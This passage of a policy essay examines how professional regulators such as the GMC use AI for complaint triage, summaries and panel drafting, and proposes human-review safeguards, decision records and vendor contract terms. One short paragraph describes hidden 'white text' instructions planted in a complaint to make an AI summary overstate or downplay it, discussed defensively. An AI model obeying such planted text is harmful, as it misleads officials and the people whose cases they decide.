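From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. *Know your ADM* (Wright, 2026) explains that the duty covers organisations bound by the Australian Privacy Principles, the core rules of the federal Privacy Act. It applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must describe the kinds of information and decisions involved. The duty applies to decisions made from the start date, even if the system is older.

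The Privacy Act covers most federal agencies and many businesses, so the federal health department will probably have to disclose its use of AI to manage non-compliance by health providers if that use significantly affects those providers. Chee and Boston warn in *Is your practice ready?* that doctors' own clinics may also have to disclose tools such as automated triage. Ahpra and the health-profession boards work under state and territory laws, so they have this duty only to the extent that those laws apply the federal Act.

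The duty can apply to a program even when a human makes the decision, which is an advantage over rules limited to fully automated decisions. Lawyers cited by Wright say the privacy regulator's broad approach may cover tools that summarise or classify content. The duty could therefore apply to a program that summarises a disciplinary file, if the summary contributes substantially to the decision.

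But a privacy policy describes a system only in general terms. A doctor might learn that an agency scores complaints, but not that it scored the complaint against her at 83, or why. Compliance may also be uneven. Wright reports that a January 2026 review of federal agencies' websites found that only 17% of the agencies disclosed using automated decision-making, and none had published a policy explaining it. Some of the other agencies may not have used it, but outsiders could hardly tell.

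### When the regulator closes a complaint

Complainants usually have fewer rights than professionals because they don't risk losing a licence. A patient whose complaint the GMC closes at triage can currently request a review under rule 12 of its procedural rules, as can anyone else with an interest in the decision. The rule also covers decisions not to refer a doctor to a tribunal at the end of an investigation.

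Knowing about a tool would help complainants use this route, because the GMC will not reassess a concern if they only restate it. A patient who learned that the official had relied on a summary that omitted her second operation could identify a specific mistake. A letter saying only that her complaint did not meet the threshold gives her much less information to use in a challenge.

Under the draft Order, the GMC would decide in its own rules whether complainants and employers could ask it to revise a decision, and on what grounds. It could also choose whether to tell a complainant the outcome of an initial assessment. The GMC could keep a review route much like the present one, but the Order would not guarantee it. The Professional Standards Authority (2024), commenting on rules for physician associates, had already complained that the early stages of the current process lack transparency.

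The Authority could not easily fill this gap. It can already take final panel decisions to court, and a proposed power would let it request revisions to a list of case examiner decisions. Neither power covers complaints closed at triage, which is where the GMC closed about 90% of the concerns it triaged in 2025. A complainant could seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful, but this can be expensive and the court would not normally decide the complaint itself.

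California's offer of an interview before it closes a quality-of-care complaint may be more useful than a later review. If the interviewer read the AI summary aloud, the patient could correct it before anybody relied on it.

### Internal appeals and outside oversight

The draft Order would give professionals a new way to challenge many decisions by the registrar or a case examiner. With the GMC's permission, they could appeal to a GMC appeal panel, which could uphold the decision, quash it, replace it or send it back. A professional who lost the appeal or was refused permission could go to court. Appeals against decisions by a fitness to practise panel would go directly to the High Court or its Scottish equivalent.

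Only the professional could use the internal appeal, which creates a problem if the appeal panel is too lenient. In its response to the consultation, the Nursing and Midwifery Council (2026) pointed out that an appeal panel's decision to overturn or modify a case examiner's outcome would not be covered by the regulator's power to revise decisions or the Professional Standards Authority's power to appeal. The Council wanted the Authority to be able to appeal against these decisions. In its *Response to consultation on reforming the GMC's legislative framework* (2026), the Authority also called for clearer safeguards around internal appeals.

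Suppose a case examiner removes a surgeon from the register, and an appeal panel reduces the penalty to six months of conditions after reading an AI summary that omits one of two injured patients. The surgeon has no reason to appeal, and the Authority has no power to. The patients would depend on the GMC to notice the error, and even then the GMC could no longer revise the decision.

The draft would also let the Authority demand information and documents it needs to oversee the GMC, and ask the High Court to enforce a demand. The GMC currently has only a general duty to cooperate. The Authority could use the new power to examine a triage tool's error rates or a sample of closed complaints, which no individual complainant could obtain. This could reveal a pattern of wrongly closed cases, though the power would not in itself allow the Authority to reopen them. The Nursing and Midwifery Council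 supported the power, while the Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates professions such as physiotherapy, raised concerns about it (HCPC (2026)).

These details come from the March 2026 draft and may change. On 3 December, the government opened a second consultation on parts of a revised draft, and the consultation closes on 11 February (Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026)). The Authority welcomed the consultation the next day, including its proposals on oversight of fitness to practise (Professional Standards Authority's *PSA welcomes second Government consultation on GMC reform* (2026)).

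### The costs of disclosure

One good reason for regulators not to disclose everything is that people could game the tool, though how easily depends on what it measures. Spittal and colleagues published how PRONE-HP assigns points, but a surgeon can't change her past complaints to lower her score. A tool that reads free text is easier to game. If a regulator published the words that raise a score, an angry patient could add them to a trivial complaint, and a careful complainant who left them out could have to wait longer. That is a reason to withhold the word list from the public, but not a reason to withhold a nurse's score from her when it contributed to her suspension.

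Complainants' privacy can be harder to protect. Telling a nurse that a score rose because "a colleague on the night shift" complained could identify a whistleblower on a small ward. A list of similar past cases could expose other patients and nurses. The regulator can remove names and describe such factors more generally, but sometimes any useful explanation would identify the source. In those cases, the EU approach of letting an authority or court see the disputed details is better than disclosing everything or refusing to explain. But if the regulator needs the whistleblower's evidence to prove the allegation, the professional will usually have to know enough about that evidence to answer it.

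Panels also need to deliberate in private so that members can test an argument and abandon it without having to defend it later. American courts already limit questions about how officials reached their decisions. A draft that a panel prepares with AI after hearing the evidence may deserve similar protection, provided that it introduces no new facts. But a risk score that staff place in the panel's papers is part of the material for the decision, and the panel's privacy does not justify withholding it from the professional.

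## How can a regulator arrange its work so that the named person decides?

A nurse or patient who spots a mistake in an AI summary can usually object only after the regulator has acted on the summary. The regulator can prevent more mistakes because it controls when staff see an AI output, what else they read and what they must write down. Guidance for regulators covers the importance of human review at length but has much less on what the reviewer should do.

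### What the guidance asks of a reviewer

In 2024 the Council on Licensure, Enforcement and Regulation (CLEAR), a membership body for regulators, adopted principles for AI in professional regulation. They call on boards to require human review of all AI-assisted decisions, including exam scores, disciplinary triage and licence approvals. The principles do not define review, so a board member who glances at the AI's score and agrees has arguably reviewed its output, as has one who reads a 600-page record. CLEAR acknowledges that its broad principles still need "translation into measurable indicators".

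CLEAR's rule is also too broad for some uses. If a computer marks a multiple-choice licensing exam, an official who checks each score can add little unless they mark the paper again. Testing the marking program and letting candidates request a recheck would be more useful.

The New Zealand Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), written for regulators of all kinds, describes having a human in the process as necessary but not sufficient, because people tend to defer to outputs that look authoritative, especially under time pressure. The Ministry wants reviewers to question outputs and to be able to defend their decisions independently of what the AI suggested. It also wants regulators to check how reviewers use the tool and to keep enough records to reconstruct each decision. But it leaves regulators to work out how much of the file a reviewer should read, how long that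 should take and whether the reviewer should see the AI's output first.

The two bodies seem to disagree about triage. CLEAR wants a human to review it, while the Ministry lists "triaging applications based on risk indicators" among the lower-risk uses of AI. Both positions make sense if the two bodies mean different things by triage. An application that software puts in the slow queue will still reach an official, but a complaint that software closes may never reach anyone.

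The UK Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lets judges use AI to summarise documents, but they "must always read the underlying documents". Farquhar's *Artificial intelligence in regulatory tribunals* (2026) applies the same rule to professional regulators' panels. The article does not bind panel members, but they can tell whether they have read the documents. It is harder for them to tell whether they have applied the "robust human scrutiny" that Farquhar's law firm, Kingsley Napley (2026), assumes when it suggests uses of AI for regulators.

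### A first view before the score

A regulator can make officials think about a case before they see the AI's answer by hiding that answer at first. The case-management system shows the complaint and its attachments, and the official enters a provisional outcome with a one-line reason. The system saves that entry and then shows the AI's score, summary or recommendation, after which the official can still change the outcome.

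In experiments, similar designs reduced over-reliance on AI, but none of the experiments took place at a professional regulator. Such a design adds a minute or two per case and causes some irritation among staff.

An official can also guess a complaint's score from its place in the queue if the software puts the highest-scoring complaints first. To prevent this, the regulator could send possible emergencies to staff at once and hand out the rest in random order.

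The regulator can also use first views to measure how the tool affects decisions. Suppose officials record first views on 1,000 complaints and change 60 of them after seeing the AI's output. A colleague then rereads those 60 complaints without seeing either answer, and agrees with the changed decision in 45 cases and the first view in 15. By that colleague's judgement, the tool led officials to correct 45 mistakes and make 15 new ones. The regulator could not learn either number just from how often officials agree with the AI.

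### The file behind the summary

Before the UK Home Office piloted a tool for summarising asylum interviews, specialists checked every summary and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to EIN, an immigration-law information service.

At the same rates, summarising the 13,465 concerns the GMC received in 2025 would have produced about 1,200 defective summaries and saved roughly 5,200 hours, the work of three or four people. The real figures would differ, because many complaints are shorter than an asylum interview. The asylum tool also uses GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, and current models are much stronger. But the calculation shows that a regulator would give up most of the time saved if it made staff read the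 originals.

The Home Office introduced the tool fully in April 2026. That month, a Home Office minister told Parliament that its design followed the "Human in the Loop" principle, so decision-makers could not use it to decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). This restriction does not require anyone to read the interview. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group criticised the lack of safeguards requiring caseworkers to check summaries against the source.

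Links to the original documents make checking faster. New Zealand's Department of Conservation has an AI assistant that answers staff questions about permits and cites the official documents it used, according to the Ministry for Regulation. A disciplinary summary could link each statement to a page in the same way. But an official can't use these links to find a witness statement that the summary left out, so the system should also list every document in the file and mark those the summary did not use.

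Someone could also manipulate a summary. The judicial guidance warns about "white text", instructions hidden in a document so that software can read them but people can't. A complainant could use it to make a trivial complaint sound urgent, or a professional could use it to make damaging evidence sound minor. An official who reads the document itself may notice that the summary doesn't match it.

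### Reasons, time and freedom to disagree

A regulator can set up its system so that officials must give a reason whether they accept or reject the AI's recommendation. The Home Office's immigration tool requires caseworkers to give one only when they reject a recommendation. The regulator's official would name the fact that supports the outcome and where it appears in the file, so "Agree with AI" would not be enough.

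The Ministry for Regulation treats it as a warning sign when staff cannot explain why they accepted or rejected an output. In *Medpro v HMRC* (2025), the Upper Tribunal argued more generally that having to write reasons "concentrates the mind". At a minute each, writing reasons for all 13,465 of the GMC's concerns would take about 225 hours a year. The greater risk is that busy staff start pasting in stock phrases, so managers need to read some of the reasons as well as count them.

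None of this works if officials have no time to read the complaints. If an official spends five hours a day on new complaints and each takes 15 minutes, she can read 20 a day. If her manager assigns her 60, the regulator has cut the reading time to five minutes each, even if its policy requires more. A caseload limit makes the regulator set the reading time openly. It addresses the problem at Cigna, where doctors signed refusals in seconds, but the evidence for it comes from such failures, not from trials of particular limits.

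Reading every concern once may take less time than regulators fear. At 15 minutes each, the GMC's concerns would take about 3,400 hours, the work of two to three people if each has 1,500 hours a year for reading. Long files and follow-up enquiries would add to that. A firm limit creates a queue when complaints rise, and a dangerous nurse may keep working while her case waits. AI can help by searching the queue for urgent complaints without closing the others.

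Officials also need to be able to override the tool without being penalised. Disagreeing should take no more steps than agreeing, and managers should leave agreement rates out of staff appraisals. If officials need a supervisor's approval to go against the tool's advice and close a complaint, they should also need it to close a similar complaint when following the advice. According to the Ministry for Regulation, authorised officers at Hutt City Council in New Zealand can override the AI at any time.

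Fasken's *Ontario Divisional Court Issues New Decision On Role Of Independent Legal Counsel* (2011) describes a case in which an Ontario doctor argued that the lawyer advising her regulator's discipline committee had made the process unfair. The court disagreed, noting that the lawyer had made clear that the committee could accept or reject her advice. A regulator can likewise tell its staff that they may accept or reject an AI tool's advice, but its targets and software must not contradict that message.

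Staff who are free to override the tool will sometimes do so wrongly, as most of the bail judges did. Managers should therefore review the quality of overrides, along with a comparable sample of cases in which staff agreed with the tool. An official who repeatedly misreads clinical records needs training whether or not the tool made the same mistake.

### Closures and severe outcomes

Software can safely move a complaint up the queue by itself, because a person will soon read it and can move it back down. Closing a complaint removes that check. A regulator can therefore set up its system to let the software raise a complaint's priority, but to accept a closure only from a named official who has opened the complaint and recorded an initial opinion.

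This rule protects against false negatives that nobody would otherwise see, and helps a regulator such as the GMC meet its duty to consider every concern. It also gives up the largest saving in staff time, because staff have to open the complaints the tool would have closed. A regulator could make an exception and let fixed rules close some complaints, such as exact duplicates. Even a complaint about somebody who seems not to be on the register deserves a quick look, because the complainant may have misspelled the name.

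A second reader is justified when a mistake would be especially harmful, such as when suspending or striking off a professional, or when closing a case that alleges sexual assault or a preventable death. The second reader should read the original file and reach a view before seeing the AI's output or the first reader's conclusion. If the two readers disagree, a third person or a panel decides.

Suppose two readers each miss one serious problem in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. If both rely on a summary that omits the problem, the second reader adds almost nothing. Something similar happened when the Home Office cited a country policy note in refusing a woman asylum, and a judge relied on the same note in rejecting her appeal. A judge in a higher tribunal found that the note appeared never to have existed, according to Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home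 Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum*. If so, neither the Home Office official nor the first judge could have read it. The headline blames AI, but a person can also invent or misremember a reference.

Second readers roughly double the reading time for the cases they cover. At the GMC, interim orders tribunals heard only 350 cases in 2025, and case examiners already work in pairs. Most of the extra time would go to rereading serious allegations that triage staff want to close.

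### Different rules for different stages

Applying every measure to every letter would waste time that staff need for dangerous cases. The requirements should be stricter when the consequences are greater and mistakes are harder to reverse. The table shows one possible arrangement.

| Stage | What AI may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting mail and checking forms | Send documents to the right team and request missing ones | Test samples and correct mistakes |
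| Deciding licence applications | Point out inconsistencies and earlier disciplinary findings | Read the application and supporting documents before refusing or restricting a licence |
| Complaint triage | Raise priority, find earlier complaints and summarise | Read the complaint and attachments, record a first view and give reasons |
| Investigation | Search records and build a linked chronology | Check it against the originals and look for evidence on both sides |
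| Interim suspension | Alert staff that a case may be urgent | Read the evidence and any reply from the professional, without seeing a risk score |
| Final findings and revocation | Search the record, and edit the reasons after the panel has decided | Read the whole record and decide the facts and penalty without an AI recommendation |

The arrangements in the last two rows bar AI from part of the decision. Professional Services Review bars it from influencing decisions at all, but a narrower ban can target the judgements for which AI advice is hardest to justify, such as whether a witness is telling the truth. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a judge used AI while deciding whether Britain's tax authority had to disclose certain documents. He considered the case suitable because it involved only written submissions, with no witnesses and no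 question of anyone's honesty. A hearing about whether a nurse falsified records involves both witnesses and a question of honesty.

The argument against a ban is that people also make serious mistakes about credibility. In *Davies v NMC* (2026), an intensive-care nurse successfully challenged a panel's findings that he had mistreated a patient. The panel had reversed the burden of proof and had not assessed the witness's credibility as a whole (Geering and Rich, 2026, *Professional Discipline Featured Update Newsletter*). A language model checking the panel's draft might have caught these errors.

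A sensible ban would cover AI recommendations on credibility, interim suspension and penalty, but allow a panel to use AI to look for mistakes after it has reached a provisional decision. If the check finds a real problem, the panel members must reconsider the evidence themselves.

Any ban also needs enforcement. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* suggests that tribunals could make decision-makers write on computers without access to generative AI, or provide an internal system that marks the text it generates. Without an approved tool, a hurried panel member might paste a confidential file into a public chatbot. Under the judicial guidance, judges should treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as published to the world.

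### Reasons that the panel never had

An AI draft can hide the absence of a decision better than a score can. For example, a panel may agree that a nurse is dishonest without working out why, then receive three persuasive paragraphs explaining the finding. The members see that the draft matches their conclusion and sign it, although its reasons, which may be good, are not why they reached that conclusion.

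A draft can also add a finding that nobody made. In *Thampi v GMC* (2026), a tribunal found that a doctor had caused a patient "psychological harm", although nobody had alleged it and no expert had given evidence of it. Geering and Rich report that the court held this was an error. Nothing suggests that the tribunal used AI, but a model asked to explain why the misconduct was serious could easily add the same unsupported finding.

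Courts have dealt with a similar problem when judges copy from the parties' arguments. In *Medpro*, a tax judge refused to allow late appeals against penalties of more than £1 million. He took most of the first 109 paragraphs of his decision from the two sides' written arguments without acknowledging it. On each point he included the winning side's submissions and left out the loser's. His own reasons were brief and did not show how much weight he gave to the taxpayer's ill-health.

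The Upper Tribunal allowed the appeal. It accepted that judges can copy text and use technology if a fair reading of the decision shows that they brought their "independent judgment to bear". In an earlier case, the Court of Appeal had criticised a judge for copying almost all of his judgment from one side, but let it stand because he had properly evaluated the issues. HMRC later appealed in *Medpro* over the Upper Tribunal's power to give guidance on late appeals, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *HM Revenue & Customs (appellant) v Medpro Healthcare Ltd & ors (respondents)* (2025).

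A Quebec court went further in 2026 and annulled an arbitrator's award because AI had generated significant parts of it. None of the rulings and articles the arbitrator cited existed. The judge found that he formally held the authority to decide but had abdicated his role in reviewing the result, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision*. The court accepted that clerks and colleagues may help with drafting if the appointed person decides. It also held that using AI does not in itself justify annulling an award, according to a summary by the law firm Fasken.

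This was a private arbitration, and the invented sources made the failure easy to spot. A stronger model might cite only real documents, which would remove the clearest sign that nobody had reviewed the draft. Panels therefore need to check both that the citations exist and that the reasons are their own.

The order of work can help. In the Ontario case, a committee member drafted the reasons after the committee had announced its decision, and its lawyer then suggested improvements. The court approved of this because the committee remained responsible for the reasons. A panel could use AI in the same way:

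1. The members agree on each disputed fact and note the evidence for it, the professional's main answer and why they accept or reject that answer.
2. AI turns the notes into a draft or edits one that a member has written.
3. A member compares the draft with the notes and removes any new ground. If the new ground seems important, the panel meets again and, where fairness requires it, hears from both sides.

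This saves less time than asking AI to write the whole decision, because writing the notes takes most of the difficult thinking. For triage, the official could write one or two sentences of reasons and let AI turn them into a polite letter.

The regulator should keep the notes, prompts and drafts. The Ontario court refused to make the committee's lawyer reveal how she had helped, because panels deliberate in private. But according to Administrative Law Matters, the Quebec ruling allows a court to inquire into those deliberations and ask for the prompts when a decision contains signs of AI use. A panel that has kept its notes could then show that it decided first.

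### A complaint about a missing dose

An invented case shows how the measures work together. Ruth Bell emails a nursing regulator about Karen Doyle, the nurse who cared for Bell's father after his hip operation. Bell writes that Doyle was curt and that her father spent the night in pain. Near the end of the email, she mentions that he never got his 10 p.m. tablet. She attaches a photograph of his electronic medication chart, which records a dose of oxycodone, a strong opioid, as given at 10 p.m. under Doyle's login.

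The regulator's software does not read the photograph. It scores the complaint at 12 out of 100, summarises it as a concern about rudeness and late pain relief, recommends closing it and drafts a letter to Bell.

In the weak workflow, Daniel Price has 80 complaints to clear that day. His screen shows the score, the summary and the letter. He decides that rudeness does not meet the threshold and clicks "approve". The system records his name, the time and the phrase "all information considered". Price has decided only on the nurse's rudeness, so no one has decided on the missing opioid.

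Three months later, a ward manager reports five more doses that patients say they never received, all recorded under Doyle's login. The software scores this complaint at 94 and summarises the case for suspending her. Doyle's reply that colleagues sometimes used her login arrives after the software has produced the summary. The interim panel reads only the summary, suspends her for a year and signs AI-written reasons stating that she has offered no explanation. The workflow that closed the first complaint too easily has now led the panel to overlook Doyle's defence.

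In the strong workflow, Priya Shah has 20 complaints that day. She reads Bell's email, opens the photograph and writes: "Chart says opioid given, patient says not. Investigate." The system shows her the score and the recommendation to close only after she has written this. It also finds an earlier complaint about missing pain relief on Doyle's ward, which Shah reads. She keeps her first view, explains why and opens an investigation.

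The investigator obtains the hospital's drug records and the staff rota. The records show two more disputed doses under Doyle's login, but the rota shows she was on a break when one of them was recorded. The investigator includes both facts in the chronology, links them to the original records and asks Doyle to respond.

The three members of the interim panel each read the records, the rota and Doyle's reply, and note a provisional view before they talk. They see no risk score. Two favour suspension, but after discussing the rota they all agree to stop Doyle handling controlled drugs while the investigation continues. They record the evidence on both sides and why a restriction is enough to protect patients. They do not decide whether she stole anything, because that is a question for a full hearing.

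With the strong workflow, Shah spends perhaps 15 minutes on this complaint and about the same on each of the other 19. She will probably close most of those as the software recommended.

### What the decision record should contain

The judge in *VP Evans* provided a useful precedent for recording the use of AI. He listed the five submissions he had considered, named the tool and explained that he had used it mainly to summarise documents. He had checked the summaries and had not used AI for legal research. He also stated that he was the decision-maker and that the judgement was entirely his.

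A regulator needs a little more detail because its tools may change from month to month. Shah's record might look like the following example, in which both the case and the legal rule are invented.

| Entry | Shah's record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Open an investigation into complaint 417 |
| Decision-maker | Priya Shah, triage officer |
| Legal power | Rule 7 of the Nursing Complaints Rules; the Registrar delegated this power to Shah in writing on 2 February 2026 |
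| Materials read | Bell's email; photograph of the medication chart; earlier complaint 193 |
| Materials not read | None |
| First view | 10:42, before any AI output: "Chart says opioid given, patient says not. Investigate." |
| AI output and version | Triage tool 3.2: score 12, "close". Summary tool 1.8: rudeness and late pain relief. Full outputs saved with the file |
| Effect of the AI output | The search found complaint 193, which supports investigating. The score and summary did not change the decision |
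| Reasons | The chart records oxycodone as given at 10 p.m., but the patient says he did not receive it. Complaint 193 describes a similar problem on the same ward. Together they raise a question about patient safety and possible dishonesty. I did not follow the recommendation to close because the summary leaves out the chart |
| Drafting | Shah wrote the reasons without AI |

If Shah had closed the complaint on the tool's advice, she would have filled in the same entries. For a suspension or revocation, the panel would also record its finding on each disputed fact and its answer to the professional's main arguments. Guidance from the AHCS, which keeps a UK register of healthcare scientists, also requires panels to explain how aggravating and mitigating factors affected a sanction.

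Detailed records take time to keep, and officials who expect a lawyer to read their first views may write something vague and safe. A regulator can reduce that risk by telling staff they may change a first view, and by not treating a change as evidence of poor work.

The system can enter times, software versions and document names automatically, but it can't detect what Shah has read. She should enter that herself, along with the first view and the reasons. If the software fills in "all documents" for her, her record will be no more reliable than Price's "all information considered".

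## Who answers when the tool or the review goes wrong?

A decision record identifies the person to question if a decision turns out badly. But a regulator can name an official who had too little time or information to prevent a mistake, and then blame that official for making it.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the person closest to it.

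One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which newspapers blamed on human error. The operators turned off pumps that would have helped to cool the core, because they thought too much water was flowing. But a valve had jammed open, no instrument directly showed the water level, and the tank they used to judge it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, but had kept the reactor running.

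Green (2021) applies a similar objection to public bodies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies still make faulty tools look safe enough to adopt, and they shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a tool to the staff who use it.

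In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial-recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the department's leaders had chosen the system.

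Daniel Price, the invented triage officer who closed a complaint about a missing opioid dose without opening the attached photograph, is in a similar position. He made a mistake, but his manager had given him 80 complaints that day, and somebody had bought a tool that ignored photographs.

Green's first claim, that reviewers cannot reliably catch a tool's mistakes, does not hold for every kind of review. He acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores. His second claim, that human review can make an unjust tool look acceptable, does not depend on the first, because this can happen even when the reviewers are excellent.

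### Testing the review before adopting the tool

Green would make the agency prove its case first. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, it would publish a report answering two questions.

The first question is whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Confirming exam results takes little discretion, so software could do most of it. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable, people should decide alone. Complaint triage needs discretion too, so even a reliable tool would have a role only if research showed that it improved officials' decisions.

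The second question is whether people can oversee the tool in practice. Green proposes running experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the tool. The agency would adopt the tool only if it improved staff decisions and staff could do the oversight expected of them. The agency would then keep monitoring overrides, including for racial disparities.

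The public or a democratically accountable body would also have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the elected council's approval before using surveillance technology. A licensing board with appointed members would not meet this condition by approving its own tool, but it could come closer by consulting the public, as agencies do on new rules.

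Any such test needs cases with known answers. In *Preparing for AI*, a white paper for regulators available from CLEAR, Forget and Leavoy suggest 100 to 300 cases with verified outcomes. That is a sensible start, but it may include too few serious complaints. If 10% of complaints are serious, 300 cases would contain about 30 serious ones. If the tool caught 24 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 61% to 92%. The regulator should therefore add more serious cases. It should also have people read the files afresh, because past rulings can be wrong.

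The main objection to Green's proposal is that it holds new tools to a standard that existing human triage may never have met. While a regulator runs experiments, dangerous professionals may keep working because nobody has reached the complaints about them. Small boards may also lack the staff for a trial. Several boards could share one, as three regulators did for the nursing-complaints tool. The trial could also measure how well officials do without software.

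### What the human is there to do

Defenders of human authority have good replies to the blame-shifting objection. One is that a person can weigh facts missing from the data. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give the example of a tool that assumes the patient can have a blood transfusion when it estimates a treatment's risk. A doctor who knows the patient refuses transfusions on religious grounds can correct the estimate. Similarly, a panel might learn that a nurse made an error while covering two wards alone.

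Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits rather than generalising from earlier ones. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* links human decision-makers to proportionality, common sense and the personal contact that lets people feel heard. A regulator can also ask an official for reasons, and can retrain or dismiss that official.

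These replies describe what a human can do, which may differ from what a busy official does. Michigan's MiDAS software accused people of unemployment-benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't answer. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a human reviewed. Human review still left a very high error rate, though the gap between the two figures does not measure its effect exactly, because the two groups of cases may have differed.

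The case is harder when the human makes the results worse, as most judges in the bail study did when they overrode the algorithm. Correcting mistakes is only one of nine purposes that Crootof and colleagues identify for involving a human. Others include giving reasons, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. They criticise policymakers for rarely stating which of these they want. The law may not settle the matter either, since Huq (2020) noted in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction had precisely defined such a right.

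A regulator has to decide what a human review is for before it can test the review. When the task is ordering a triage queue, the purpose is nearly all accuracy. If staff make the order worse by rearranging it on instinct, the regulator should let the tool set the order and have people read the complaints. When a panel decides whether to strike off a nurse, the review is also meant to hear her account and give her reasons she can challenge. Those purposes are worth keeping even if a model predicts future complaints better than the panel does, because a prediction cannot establish what she did.

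That argument has limits. A patient injured by a dangerous surgeon gains nothing from the dignity of the process that kept the surgeon at work, so a regulator still needs to know how many serious cases its reviewers miss. And an official is a moral crumple zone if their only real function is to take responsibility for a result they lack the time or power to change.

### Dividing the duties

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that oversight can be spread across individuals, layers of management and organisations. This is realistic, since no triage officer can audit a vendor. But if everyone is partly responsible, each can blame the others. The table shows one workable way to divide responsibility.

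| Who | What they must do | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | Consider the evidence, reach a view and report suspected faults | A careless decision, judged by the time and information available |
| Executive who owns the tool | Test it, set thresholds and caseloads, monitor it and switch it off if necessary | Bad settings, impossible workloads and faults that proper testing would have found |
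| Governing board | Decide whether to use the tool, set acceptable error rates and examine audit results | Adopting or keeping a tool without good evidence |
| Vendor | Disclose limits, announce changes, supply logs and repair faults | Defects and undisclosed changes, under the contract |
| Outside overseer | Examine audits, sample cases and publish findings | Failing to use its powers when there are warning signs |

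Under this division, Price answers for approving the closure without opening the photograph. The executive answers for giving him 80 complaints and for not discovering that the tool skipped photographs. If the vendor hid that limit, the regulator may have a claim against it. The board answers for the decision to use the tool if it never asked for test results. Green would likewise reduce, but not remove, the blame on staff whom an agency asked to do something unrealistic.

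The regulator keeps the legal power to decide. A contract can make the vendor pay for a fault, but the regulator still has to justify closing the case to the patient.

Naming someone in the table is of little use unless that person had some control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a suitable test, which is whether the system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. The Clean Energy Regulator, which runs Australian carbon schemes and does not license professionals, makes its chair accountable for AI overall, while four officials below the chair share responsibility for assessing proposals and deploying tools safely. Sharing responsibility brings in more expertise, but a professional regulator would do better to name one executive for each tool, so that it can be switched off without waiting for a committee.

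### What the contract should require

The executive can't investigate a fault if the vendor holds all the records. *Preparing for AI* recommends contract terms that would help:

- **Logs:** the regulator can export each prompt and response, with the user, the time and the version of the model.
- **Model changes:** the vendor gives 30 days' notice of material changes and lets the regulator return to the previous version.
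- **Testing and audit:** the regulator has audit rights and can run its own test cases, and the vendor cooperates with tests for bias.
- **Incidents:** the vendor reports them within a fixed period, such as 72 hours, and the regulator can switch the tool off by itself.

The notice period is especially useful because it gives the regulator time to run its test cases on the new version before staff rely on it.

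Forget and Leavoy work with GRCS Partners, a consultancy that sells advice on AI governance, and they drew on interviews with nine practitioners. One of them, Paul Byrne of the Irish Medical Council, said compelling uses of AI by regulators were "scarcely seen so far". The terms are sensible advice, but there is little evidence yet from regulators that have enforced them.

Forget and Leavoy also wrote the terms for a fast purchasing route, which they limit to low-risk trials that do not affect anyone's rights. A tool that influences which doctors a regulator investigates would not qualify. A contract for such a tool needs at least these terms and probably two more. One would extend access to outside overseers, courts and experts acting for a professional, under confidentiality rules where necessary. The other would set out who pays for tracing and reopening cases after a fault.

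A small board with a cheap subscription may be unable to negotiate any of this. It can still use the service for meeting minutes and correspondence, but should not use it for case files unless the board can get the logs.

### Does the review work?

A tool needs supervision after it has been approved. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) reviewed earlier research and interviewed civil servants. They found that public bodies tend to rely on occasional approvals by separate compliance units, and they argue that AI agents need continuous supervision. A triage tool also needs continuous supervision if the vendor keeps updating it or the complaints change.

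A regulator can measure its reviewers in several ways, but each measure can mislead.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A sudden change, or an official who never disagrees | A very accurate tool and a careless official can both produce a low rate |
| Time per case | Approvals too fast for anybody to have read the file | An official can leave a file open without reading it |
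| Planted test cases | How often staff catch known mistakes | Staff may recognise the tests |
| Outcomes by group | Different treatment of similar cases | The groups' cases may really differ, and small groups give unreliable figures |
| Blind re-review of closed cases | Serious complaints that both the tool and the official missed | The second reader may make the same mistake |

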